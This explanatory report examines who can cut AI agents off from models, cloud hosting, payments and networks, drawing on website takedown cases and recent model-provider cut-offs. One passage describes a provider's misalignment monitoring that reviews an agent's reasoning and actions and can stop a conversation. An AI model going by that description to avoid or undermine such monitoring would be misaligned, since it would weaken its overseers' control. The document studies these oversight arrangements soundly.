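# Who Decides When AI Agents Lose Access to Models and Cloud Computing

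## What does an AI agent depend on, and who can switch it off?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, taking actions through tools and accounts. It can read mail, search a database, fill in a form or pay a bill. Most capable agents do their reasoning by sending text over the internet to a company that runs the model, then act on the text they get back. The rest of their software often runs on rented computers. Such an agent works only while several companies keep serving the person or firm operating it. A cut-off is any withdrawal of model or cloud access, whether it affects one account or everyone who uses a model.

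An online lamp shop, for example, might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy, tells a payment firm to return £60, marks the order as refunded and replies. The shop is the agent's operator, which means it runs the agent and holds the accounts the agent depends on. The customer is an end user, who relies on the agent but has no contract with the suppliers behind it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a cloud company hosts the running program, a second company controls the model, and others run the tools, while the application's owner provides the code and the sensitive data.

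### The model

A model provider runs an AI model, on its own or rented machines, and sells access to it. The agent reaches the model through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests and get answers. A single refund may take a dozen requests, each carrying a key, a secret string that ties it to the shop's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that operators accept this dependence because a hosted model spares them the cost and engineering of running their own and gives them immediate access to the strongest models.

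The simplest way to cut off an agent is to revoke its key. Its next request returns an error, and the agent stops there. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists other refusals with the same effect, including those for a request from an unsupported country, an exhausted prepaid balance and a monthly limit. The customer with the broken lamp cannot tell which refusal stopped the agent, although one may be a penalty and another the result of an unpaid bill.

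Providers tend to act against misuse in steps. Their acceptable use policies, which are part of their terms, list forbidden uses and allow them to suspend offenders. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers GPT-5 and later models, the company may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If an organisation repeatedly triggers the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

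How far a suspension reaches can depend on whether the operator has already given each end user a separate identifier. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that has done so may lose access only for the suspect user, after human review and warnings, while one that has not may lose access for the whole organisation. However, OpenAI also states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier blocked under its general safety checks.

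A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30. A retirement also affects people who use the model through another company's product. Make, whose customers build their own automations on its platform, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either of two older Claude models would fail after that date.

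Switching the agent's program to another provider is a fairly small job, but checking whether the new model applies the refund policy as the old one did takes longer. Anthropic advises customers to test replacements well before a retirement date. The same model is sometimes still available elsewhere, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions of Claude they operate. The shop could also use an open-weight model, whose files it can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. But as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes, an agent that calls a hosted model can run from a consumer laptop, whereas one that runs its own model needs the computing power to do so. A shop without that computing power has to rent it, and so depends more on its cloud provider.

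### The cloud host

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and networking. The customer often gets a virtual machine, which Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, describes as a virtual version of a physical resource. The refund agent's program runs on one, perhaps alongside the order database and the shop's website.

Cutting off a cloud account stops everything that shares it. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, customers must fix a policy violation immediately, or Google may suspend the project (its unit for grouping a customer's resources) and shut down everything running in it. Google may also suspend a billing account for a missed payment, suspected fraud or a breach of terms, which stops every resource attached to that account. The owner of a suspended project gets an email explaining how to appeal, and Google marks the project for deletion after nine months.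 Google Cloud warns that even after access is restored, customers may have to restart some machines by hand, and machines with one type of local disk cannot restart at all.

A shop can easily find computing power elsewhere, but its data are harder to replace. It can rebuild in days if it has a recent backup at another company. If its only copy is in the suspended account, it can't rebuild until the provider restores access. Large clouds also sell access to models. Brackett gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers Anthropic's models among others. A shop that buys its machines and its model through the same cloud account can lose both in a single decision.

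### Identity, payment and the network

The refund agent also has to prove its identity and move money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts identity registries, payment systems, and shared logging and reputation systems as infrastructure for agents. If the identity service disables the agent's login, the model and the machine still work, but the agent cannot open the shop's mailbox. Websites and tools may also set their own conditions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) foresees services that reject an agent's request unless its identifier carries certain guarantees, for instance about security.

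If a payment firm closes the shop's account, refunds and sales stop at once. Replacing the firm may take longer than replacing a model, because the shop must pass identity checks again under know-your-customer rules, which require payment firms to verify who their customers are before or while serving them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) predicts that agents will select, pay and coordinate outside services themselves. The list of suppliers may then no longer be fixed, and an operator might not know in advance which supplier could halt a task by refusing service.

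Firms that carry web traffic can also cut the agent off. Many websites sit behind a content delivery network, a set of servers spread around the world to shorten the distance to users. If such a network blocks the agent, the agent loses access to every site behind it, which might include the courier's tracking page. The shop could also lose its own web address. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sends daily notices for five days when an account closes, then suspends the web addresses registered through that account. Messages that customers send to the shop at a suspended address would not get through. For addresses held with Amazon's own registrar, the company also gives notice that they will be deleted in 30 days.

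A chokepoint is a supplier that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Customers differ in how long they can wait for a replacement. The lamp shop could handle refunds by hand for a week, but a travel company with thousands of cancellations an hour could not. When hosts, networks, payment firms and similar suppliers decide whom to serve based on conduct or content, it is called infrastructure moderation. The practice developed around websites and fits agents imperfectly.

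### Why an agent is not a website

When a host drops a website, the site goes offline, and an owner with a copy can put it up somewhere else. An agent that is cut off may also leave a task half done. If it loses access after the payment firm has sent the £60 but before it has marked the order as refunded, the next person to open the file will see an unpaid claim and may well pay it again.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a single conversation with the model. The review runs while the agent works, so an action may already be complete when the system flags it. OpenAI warns that stopping a conversation does not undo earlier actions, that the system can flag legitimate activity, and that customers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

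Restoring the agent from a saved copy does not solve the problem. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of such restorations, models an outside world that "does not roll back with the agent". A refund agent restored to the minute before it paid a customer has no record of the payment. Engineers therefore pair a restart with compensating actions. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rollback includes a step to reverse each action that has already taken effect, where such a step exists. For a refund, that would mean charging the customer again, which most shops would be reluctant to do.

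*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the duty of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. In the lamp shop's case, that means the shop or its cloud host. The model provider runs none of the shop's software, so under this principle it could halt the agent and leave others to reverse the effects.

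The agent's credentials also keep working after it is cut off. If a model provider refuses service, the program on the shop's machine still has working keys to the mailbox and the payment account. A suspended cloud account may be worse. The customer cannot reach its running machines, yet Amazon does not immediately terminate them, according to an answer in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a thread on Amazon's customer forum, AWS re:Post. A careful shop would cancel the agent's payment keys at the payment firm without waiting to regain access to its cloud account.

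One account may also support many agents. Chocron and colleagues point out that a single operator runs many agents at once and that one task can spawn several more. Suppose the lamp shop rents its agent from a software company that serves two hundred shops through one account with a model provider. If one shop uses the agent for fraud and the software company has not tagged its users separately, the other 199 may also lose the agent that handles their refunds.

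### What each supplier can see

The model provider receives the text of every request and can match it to an account. It sees the customer's complaint, the order details that the agent pasted in, and the model's decision to refund £60. Chocron and colleagues note that the provider sees only what crosses its API, and not the agent's tools, surroundings or actions in the world. It cannot tell whether the order was real or whether the refund was paid. It can refuse one request and answer the next. OpenAI can stop one conversation without affecting the rest of the account, but only where requests preserve the conversation in certain ways. For some other requests, it can only send an alert.

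A cloud host sees far less. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), companies that rent out computing power know their customers' names and billing details, which hardware each customer uses and for how long, and often how much power and network capacity the work consumes. By design, they typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data. The study therefore rated cutting off an account as highly feasible, and cutting off a particular model as not yet possible without such an inspection.

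Heim and colleagues were considering very large AI projects, which run on tens of thousands of specialised chips and leave a pattern that can be recognised from outside. The refund agent leaves no such pattern, because the heavy computing happens at the model provider. To its host, it probably looks like any other small web application. The host can stop the machine, the project or the account, but it cannot tell a bad refund from a good one.

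The distinction between these two kinds of company has exceptions. A cloud that sells models through a service such as Bedrock handles the requests as well as the machines. Some providers promise business customers not to keep logs, although *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that they may still monitor for abuse in real time. If the shop runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, no model provider sees its requests. Usually, though, the supplier that can take narrow action is also the one that reads its customers' traffic. A person harmed by an agent usually cannot tell which model or account it uses, so the complaint may well go to a host that can take only broad action.

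### How a cut-off can be lawful and still unaccountable

Three terms from political and legal theory describe what can go wrong here. A decision-maker has legitimacy when those affected have good reason to accept its right to decide. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can correct or punish it. Due process is fair procedure, which requires notice, reasons, a chance to answer, and impartial review. None of these is the same as legality. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) observe in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that digital platforms already make, implement and enforce rules for their users, and that researchers have long criticised those rules as procedurally illegitimate, a criticism that does not depend on any platform having broken the law.

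Suppose a manufacturer recalls a lamp that overheats. Four hundred customers write to the shop in one morning, many in identical words because they copied the manufacturer's template. The model provider's automatic check wrongly flags the messages as refund fraud and suspends the shop's account. The suspension is lawful if the contract allows suspension on suspicion and the provider has no duty to serve, which is a utility's legal duty to accept all customers on reasonable and equal terms.

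The provider emails the shop, naming the policy but not the requests that triggered the check. The shop writes to the support address and explains the recall. Four days later the team that runs the checks sends a standard reply, and on the seventh day access returns. The shop was notified and had somewhere to write, but it received no reasons it could answer and no review by anyone outside that team. The provider doesn't have to explain the mistake to anyone with the power to correct it. If it publishes a transparency report, which gives regular figures on enforcement actions and government demands, the case is counted among the suspensions but not identified as an error. The customers who waited a week for their money have no contract with the model provider, and most never learn that it exists.

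## What happened when infrastructure companies dropped websites?

Companies that host websites or carry their traffic chose whom to serve long before anyone ran an AI agent. Most of those choices went unnoticed, but five between 2010 and 2022 drew wide attention, and the companies publicly explained them. In two cases, Amazon stopped hosting the site. In the other three, Cloudflare, which runs a content delivery network and protects websites from attacks, withdrew that protection.

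| Website | Who acted | Stated ground | Warning | Time offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, December 2010 | Amazon | No rights in the documents; risk of injury | None mentioned | Hours |
| Daily Stormer, August 2017 | Cloudflare | Site claimed Cloudflare secretly supported it | None mentioned | Accounts conflict |
| 8chan, August 2019 | Cloudflare | Lawlessness that led to deaths | Same day | Not stated; it returned |
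| Parler, January 2021 | Apple, Google, Amazon | Failure to remove incitement to violence | About a day from Apple and Amazon | About five weeks |
| Kiwi Farms, September 2022 | Cloudflare | Immediate threat to human life | None mentioned | Not stated |

### Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables on November 28, 2010. Within hours, the site was hit by a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. According to the Associated Press (2010), WikiLeaks then moved from its Swedish host to servers rented from Amazon, which had enough capacity to withstand the attack.

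WikiLeaks stayed on Amazon's servers for a few days at most. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks* records that committee staff contacted Amazon on Tuesday to ask for an explanation, and that Amazon told them on Wednesday morning it had stopped hosting the site. The committee's chairman, Senator Joe Lieberman, then called on every other company serving WikiLeaks to do the same. By the committee's account, Amazon made its decision after the staff's private inquiry but before Lieberman's public call, whereas the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011) presents the decision as a response to that call.

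Amazon denied that the inquiry or the attacks had prompted it to act, saying it had fended off the attacks. According to its statement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), its terms required customers to own or control the rights to their content and not to cause injury with it. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks plainly didn't control the rights to classified documents and could not credibly have redacted 250,000 of them carefully enough to protect innocent people.

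Neither of Amazon's reasons was very strong. Boing Boing objected that US law gives the federal government no copyright in its own documents. Amazon was also judging how carefully WikiLeaks had redacted documents that hardly anyone outside WikiLeaks and its newspaper partners had seen. WikiLeaks held more than 250,000 cables but had released only 272 by November 30, according to press reports that Benkler cites. Many newspapers made the same mistake as Amazon. Of 111 newspaper stories that Benkler classified, 68 wrongly stated that WikiLeaks had released thousands of cables or the whole collection.

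The timing shows that a question from a senator's staff was enough to put a customer's account under review at a very awkward moment for the company, but it doesn't prove that Amazon gave way to the committee. Benkler adds that because no official had ordered anything, no court could review the decision. He thinks a formal order to remove the cables would probably have failed under the First Amendment.

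Amazon had also dropped everything WikiLeaks kept on its servers. In PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010), John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that much of the site had nothing to do with the leaked documents.

Other suppliers followed within days. EveryDNS, which directed visitors from WikiLeaks' web address to its server, dropped the site, saying that attacks on it were harming other customers. The Register's *Wikileaks' DNS pulls plug, citing collateral DDoS damage* (2010) reports that EveryDNS gave 24 hours' notice by email, Twitter and website chat, and got no reply. PayPal suspended WikiLeaks' account on December 4, and MasterCard and Visa soon cut off payments. A PayPal executive explained that the State Department had deemed WikiLeaks' activities illegal. Benkler read the department's letter and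 found only a claim that someone had illegally supplied the documents to WikiLeaks. PayPal seems to have treated that carefully worded claim as a finding that WikiLeaks itself had broken the law.

### Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer, 2017

In August 2017, the hosting company GoDaddy gave the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, 24 hours to find another provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Cloudflare ended its own service to the site the same week and barred the site's owners from ever signing up again.

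Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, decided to drop the Daily Stormer. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, he cited a clause in the company's terms that let it drop any user at its sole discretion. He said the tipping point came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their views. Nothing about the site's content had changed. New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) quotes a blunter email in which Prince told his staff that the site's owners were "assholes and I'd had enough". According to Fortune (2017), he also called the decision "arbitrary" and conceded that he had too much power.

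Most of Prince's public post argues against what he had just done. He wrote that due process means, at a minimum, that people can know in advance which rules a system will follow. Under a sole-discretion clause, customers know that they may lose service but not what for, and no Cloudflare rule had listed boasting of the company's support as grounds for removal.

Prince also said that the first requests to drop the site came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could knock the site offline themselves. Cloudflare did not host the Daily Stormer, so ending its service did not delete the site. It left the site exposed to attack, which in effect left the job of taking it offline to people who were breaking the law. Prince acknowledged that a controversial site without a network like his would not stay up for long.

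### Cloudflare and 8chan, 2019

Two years later a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He appeared to have posted a statement beforehand on 8chan, a forum with almost no moderation. Stratechery's *A Framework for Moderation* notes that this was the third such attack that year, after those in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Poway, California. Cloudflare dropped the forum, and the article describes the response as nearly universal relief.

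Cloudflare told 8chan that it would end service at midnight that day. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince wrote that the forum might not have broken the letter of the law but had created a community that revelled in violating its spirit. He said Cloudflare would tolerate reprehensible content but not platforms that were "lawless by design" and had directly inspired tragic events.

This is closer to a rule than anything in the 2017 post, and a forum's owners could at least have tried to comply with it. But Cloudflare announced it in the same post as 8chan's removal. The two earlier attacks had happened months before, and Prince did not explain why two were not enough to remove the site but three were. He acknowledged that removing 8chan eased the pressure on Cloudflare but would do nothing about why people turn to hate.

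### Apple, Google, Amazon and Parler, 2021

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives that moderated posts as little as it could. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Two days later, Apple emailed Parler examples of users calling for violence. Apple gave the company 24 hours to remove all such content and send a plan for better moderation, or lose its place in the App Store. Input's *Apple tells Parler it has 24 hours to clean house* prints the email in full. Google suspended Parler's app that same evening, saying it had reminded the company of its policy in recent months. Apple removed the app on January 9.

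Amazon, which hosted Parler, told it in a letter the same day that it would suspend its account just before midnight on January 10. In the letter, which BuzzFeed News obtained, Amazon said that it had reported 98 posts inciting violence over several weeks and that Parler still had not taken many of them down. Parler had proposed using volunteers to find the rest, but Amazon didn't believe they could keep up. BuzzFeed News also reported that Amazon was under pressure from employees, who had publicly called for a ban, and from an outside petition with thousands of signatures.

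How much warning Parler had depends on whether the concerns Amazon says it raised count as a warning. In the lawsuit Parler filed the next morning, Amazon said it had raised concerns repeatedly. Parler said it first heard it was in breach of contract only hours before losing service, and that Amazon had until then seemed keen to sell it more services. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) sets out both accounts. It also notes that Parler did not deny that the posts broke Amazon's rules, and that Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Parler blamed the backlog on a sudden rush of new users.

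The suspension took all of Parler's 15 million accounts offline, though nobody suggested that most of their holders had incited anything. Amazon said it objected because Parler could not find and remove violent posts, which is a fault of the whole service. That is a better reason for removing a whole site than the one Amazon gave in 2010. It also reflects a host's limited options, since Amazon could suspend Parler's account but left Parler to delete posts.

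Parler's chief executive, John Matze, called the removals a coordinated attack. Two Republican lawmakers, Buck and Lee (2021), thought the timing at least gave that appearance and wrote to Apple, Google and Amazon to ask whether they had been in contact. Fortune (2021) reports that Apple replied that it had decided independently and had not consulted the other two. Companies watching the same news can act within the same three days without talking to each other, and the effect on Parler was the same either way.

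### Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, 2022

Users of the forum Kiwi Farms stalked and harassed people online and sometimes in person. In August 2022 Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, led a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. The company responded on August 31 with *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, in which Prince and Starzak wrote that voluntarily ending a customer's protection against attack was the wrong policy, however despicable the customer. They compared this to a fire department refusing to put out fires in the homes of people of bad character.

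Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms three days later. Prince wrote in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that threats on the site had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an emergency and an immediate threat to human life. Cloudflare had alerted police in several jurisdictions, but the danger was growing faster than the police were responding. He insisted that the August 31 policy still stood.

Prince said that Cloudflare was not acting directly because of the campaign, but by his own account the campaign led to the block indirectly, because the forum's users felt attacked and responded with the threats that prompted it. Fortune (2022) called the decision an about-face, though it may have been right. If the threats were as serious as Prince believed, someone could have died while Cloudflare waited for a court. He complained that no procedure existed for getting a fast decision from legal authorities in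 such a case. Cloudflare therefore decided alone, and the public has only the company's description of the threats.

In the same post, Prince wrote that it would have been appropriate for Cloudflare to wait for legal process before dropping 8chan and the Daily Stormer, though in 2019 he had called dropping 8chan "the right thing to do".

### Cloudflare's doubts about its own authority

Each time Prince explained one of these decisions at length, he questioned his company's right to make it. In 2017 he wrote that courts, legislators and law enforcement had the political legitimacy to decide which content to restrict, and that companies should not make that decision. In the 8chan post he said that Cloudflare's commercial success did not give it "the political legitimacy to make determinations on what content is good and bad". The company repeated the point in its August 2022 policy and acted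 against it three days later.

By then the claim had become narrower. Prince and Starzak said Cloudflare had no authority to police customers who bought only protection from attack, or basic services such as directing traffic to the right server. Where Cloudflare stored the content, they accepted an obligation to restrict it and promised to do so as narrowly as possible. Cloudflare would not automatically cut off a shopping platform with millions of customers because one merchant broke the rules. A software company that serves two hundred shops through one account with a model provider would want the same promise from that provider.

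The 2022 post also reported that after each of the first two terminations, Cloudflare saw "a dramatic increase in authoritarian regimes" asking it to stop protecting human rights organisations. They often quoted Cloudflare's own justifications back to it. In 2017, Prince had predicted that it would be a little harder to refuse a government that wanted a site taken down.

The claim is plausible, but Cloudflare is its only source. In the post, the company doesn't say how many demands it received, which governments made them, or whether any succeeded. It also published the post while campaigners were pressing it to drop another customer, so it had a strong reason to emphasize the harms of doing so.

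The change in Cloudflare's public commitments is easier to check than any change in the number of demands it received. From 2013, Cloudflare stated in its transparency reports that it had never terminated a customer because of political pressure. It meant such statements to help it resist government demands, since giving in to one would mean withdrawing the statement. According to Techdirt, Cloudflare added an asterisk and an explanation after the Daily Stormer decision, then deleted the line after dropping 8chan. Whether or not demands increased, the company had lost one of its arguments for refusing them.

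### Why some sites recovered faster than others

WikiLeaks was down for some hours on December 1, 2010, and came back with a Swedish provider. When EveryDNS dropped it the next night, the site went down for several more hours, according to Fox Business' *WikiLeaks Out for Hours After U.S. Firm Pulls Plug*, and then reappeared at a Swiss address. WikiLeaks had little to rebuild because its main asset was a set of documents that any host could store. It could also call on sympathetic suppliers in several countries.

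Parler had a much harder time. Matze at first expected to be back within a week. He later told users it would take longer because most of Parler's other vendors had dropped it too, S&P Global reported. On January 21, when the judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, Parler had only a bare page that relied on a Russian-owned company (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It returned on February 15 on SkySilk, a small cloud provider in Los Angeles (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). Older posts were missing (SiliconANGLE, 2021, *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host*), although Amazon had promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it.

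Parler took longer still to get back into the app stores. Apple readmitted it in April 2021, but Google waited until September 2022, after Parler had added further moderation measures, according to Axios' *Google brings Parler back to Google Play Store* (2022). WCBU's *After Weeks Of Being Offline, Parler Finds A New Web Host* (2021) reports that Parler relaunched with new rules and a promise to remove incitement. So a cut-off can force a customer to reform if it wants to keep doing business with mainstream suppliers.

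Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says the Daily Stormer quickly came back online through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, and that the site boasted of having more readers than ever. Reports from 2017 describe a longer absence. Fortune found on August 18 that ordinary browsers could not reach the site, and New America wrote at the end of November that it had moved to the dark web, which requires special software. The site may have come and gone in between. If Prince is right, Cloudflare's decision left the site online with a supplier less willing to obey a court.

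An AI agent's operator is more likely to be in Parler's position than WikiLeaks's. If it relies on linked accounts for its model, servers, payments and identity, it can lose several of them once the first supplier's decision becomes public. It also can't restore service by copying its files to a host in Sweden, as WikiLeaks did.

### Decisions that never reach the news

These five cases are famous because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how infrastructure companies normally treat customers. In a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, a person familiar with Amazon's practice said that decisions like the one on Parler were rare and always went to Andy Jassy, then head of its cloud business. Evidence of child sexual abuse, by contrast, could bring a swift and nearly automatic response. If Amazon suspended a shop for suspected fraud, Jassy probably wouldn't review the decision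 and the company probably wouldn't explain it publicly.

Cloudflare receives thousands of calls a day to stop protecting a site because of its content. Judging by its stated policy, it refuses most of them, and most never make the news. Three prominent terminations among the more than 19 million sites and services it protected in 2019 cannot show how often it wrongly drops a small customer, how much notice such customers usually get, or whether their appeals succeed. The reported outages may also be misleading, because reporters noticed when WikiLeaks and Parler came back, but a small site that disappeared for good would leave little record.

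The day after Amazon dropped WikiLeaks, Human Rights First (2010) urged it to explain how it had reached the decision. Ten years later, Buck and Lee asked Amazon, Apple and Google 33 questions, including how many businesses each company had reviewed, suspended and terminated in 2020, whether customers could appeal, and whether anyone from outside the company took part.

Hosts would also need different evidence to act against agents. According to the Bloomberg report, Amazon builds its case against a customer from public material, such as screenshots of posts, without examining the private data on its servers. That works for a social network, but an agent that handles refunds leaves no public posts for a host to check.

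## When have AI and cloud providers cut off their own customers?

Amazon and Cloudflare dropped websites mostly because of what people posted on them. In their best-known cut-offs, model providers have acted for other reasons, refusing to supply a company because a rival had bought it, restricting subscribers for running another firm's agent, and closing accounts because an automated check went wrong. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 because of what the unit was doing, which makes that case the closest to the website ones. No government ordered any of these cut-offs.

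### OpenAI and Cursor, 2026

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. Its maker buys access to models from several providers and passes their answers on to developers, so a provider that drops Cursor also affects everyone who works in it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed on August 14, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12, 76 days later.

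OpenAI could do this because its contract had a change-of-control clause, which gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. November 12 was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the clause probably counted from the closing date. If OpenAI had let the period run out, it would presumably have needed a breach or some other ground in the contract to cancel.

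OpenAI's complaint was about Musk's other companies. It did not accuse Cursor of a breach, and it praised Cursor's team, with whom it had worked for nearly four years. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Cursor handles many of OpenAI's answers, so it was plausible that SpaceX might misuse them. But this was a prediction about SpaceX, and Cursor could not have prevented the cut-off by behaving better. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure.

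OpenAI also said that it would not supply Cursor with future models during the notice period, including Astra, the more powerful model it was about to release. It cited a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra. Withholding new models was itself an immediate penalty, because developers choose coding tools partly for the newest models and Cursor's competitors could offer Astra.

Truell played down the damage, saying that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Many developers publicly doubted the figure, and Cursor is its only source. Even if the figure is right, it is an average, and a team that had built and tested its work around an OpenAI model would have lost that model entirely. Cursor was better protected because it also offered Claude and Gemini and had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's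 AI business in July. Constantin concluded that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed.

OpenAI suggested several ways for developers to keep using its models inside Cursor. They could enter their own OpenAI key, install OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as an extension, or connect through an account with another seller of the models, such as Amazon. Using their own key would add a separate bill and work only for chat and for agents running on their own machines. OpenAI warned that neither their own key nor an account with another seller would work for cloud and background agents, automations or Cursor's command-line version, because Cursor supplies the models for those features itself. Developers who typed questions into Cursor faced some inconvenience, but a team whose agents fixed bugs overnight on Cursor's servers would have had to switch models or move the work elsewhere.

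OpenAI never carried out its plan to cut off SpaceX's access to its models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) describes a new deal that keeps the models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Faisal's *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that the companies announced the deal on December 2. The deal covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and neither company disclosed the financial terms. The proposed shutoff date had passed almost three weeks before the announcement, so OpenAI apparently kept supplying the older models in the meantime.

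The contract was new in December, though the record of Musk's companies hadn't changed since August. OpenAI had said in its August notice that it usually relies on custom contracts to keep large partners within its terms. It may have obtained the safeguards it wanted, a better price, or both, and the threat of a cut-off would have helped it negotiate for either. Developers had no part in the negotiation and spent three months having to plan for a cut-off that didn't happen.

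### Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025

Anthropic gave Windsurf, another AI coding tool, far less time. In the spring of 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for all of it. Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other companies that served Claude, but it could not get enough. It stopped offering the models to free users unless they supplied their own API keys, and cut its price for Google's Gemini.

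Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained the decision at a TechCrunch conference that week, saying it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for customers it expected to keep. Kaplan was unusually frank about these ordinary business reasons. The shortage also explains some of the hurry, since other customers couldn't use the capacity reserved for Windsurf.

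However, OpenAI never owned Windsurf. Windsurf's users lost the models in June because Anthropic acted on a reported sale, which collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and several of his colleagues, and the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the business. Claude returned to Windsurf soon afterwards. OpenAI at least waited until SpaceX had completed its purchase.

Cursor's 76 days came from a contract it had negotiated as a large customer. Windsurf's contract terms are not public, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic gave the minimum notice it had promised or had promised none. A smaller operator on standard terms probably would not get a custom clause.

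In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools in breach of its terms. It said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety tests and for comparing models. That exception is sensible because a company can't check a competitor's claims about a model it can't use.

### Third-party agents on consumer subscriptions

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. It can read their messages, manage their files and run commands with little supervision. Users can pay for the model behind it through an API account, which charges for each request, or a consumer subscription, which costs a fixed sum each month. Providers set subscription limits for people, who pause to read answers and sleep at night, but OpenClaw can work around the clock. Many people therefore connected it to a subscription by reusing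 the login token that a provider's own app receives when a subscriber signs in.

In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking outside tools that used its subscribers' login tokens. In February, it clarified in its documentation that subscribers could use those tokens only with its own products. In April, it told subscribers, about a day in advance, that their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools. Subscribers could keep using the tools if they paid for extra usage or opened an API account. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said the company had not built its subscriptions for the way these tools use a model. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee.

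Google took a harsher step in February, when it suspended access to Antigravity, its app for coding with agents, for subscribers who had used their Antigravity login to run OpenClaw. Some of them were paying about $250 a month and said Google had not warned them. Mohan, who by then was working on Antigravity at Google, said the misuse had badly degraded the service for everyone else. He conceded that some of the suspended users had not known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called Google's response draconian. OpenAI, which had hired Steinberger that month, let its own subscribers connect OpenClaw to their plans.

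Anthropic and Google both still allowed OpenClaw at API prices, so the dispute was mainly about money. The providers had a fair case, since a fixed-price subscription only works if heavy users are rare, and other subscribers were getting slower service. But an agent that a user had set up to sort the morning's email could stop working at short notice, and paying API prices instead might cost several times as much. The rule also favoured the providers' own agents, which the subscription still covered.

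Steinberger lost his own Claude account in April. He posted the suspension notice online and had the account back within hours. An Anthropic engineer replied publicly that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

### Google's mistaken suspension, November 2026

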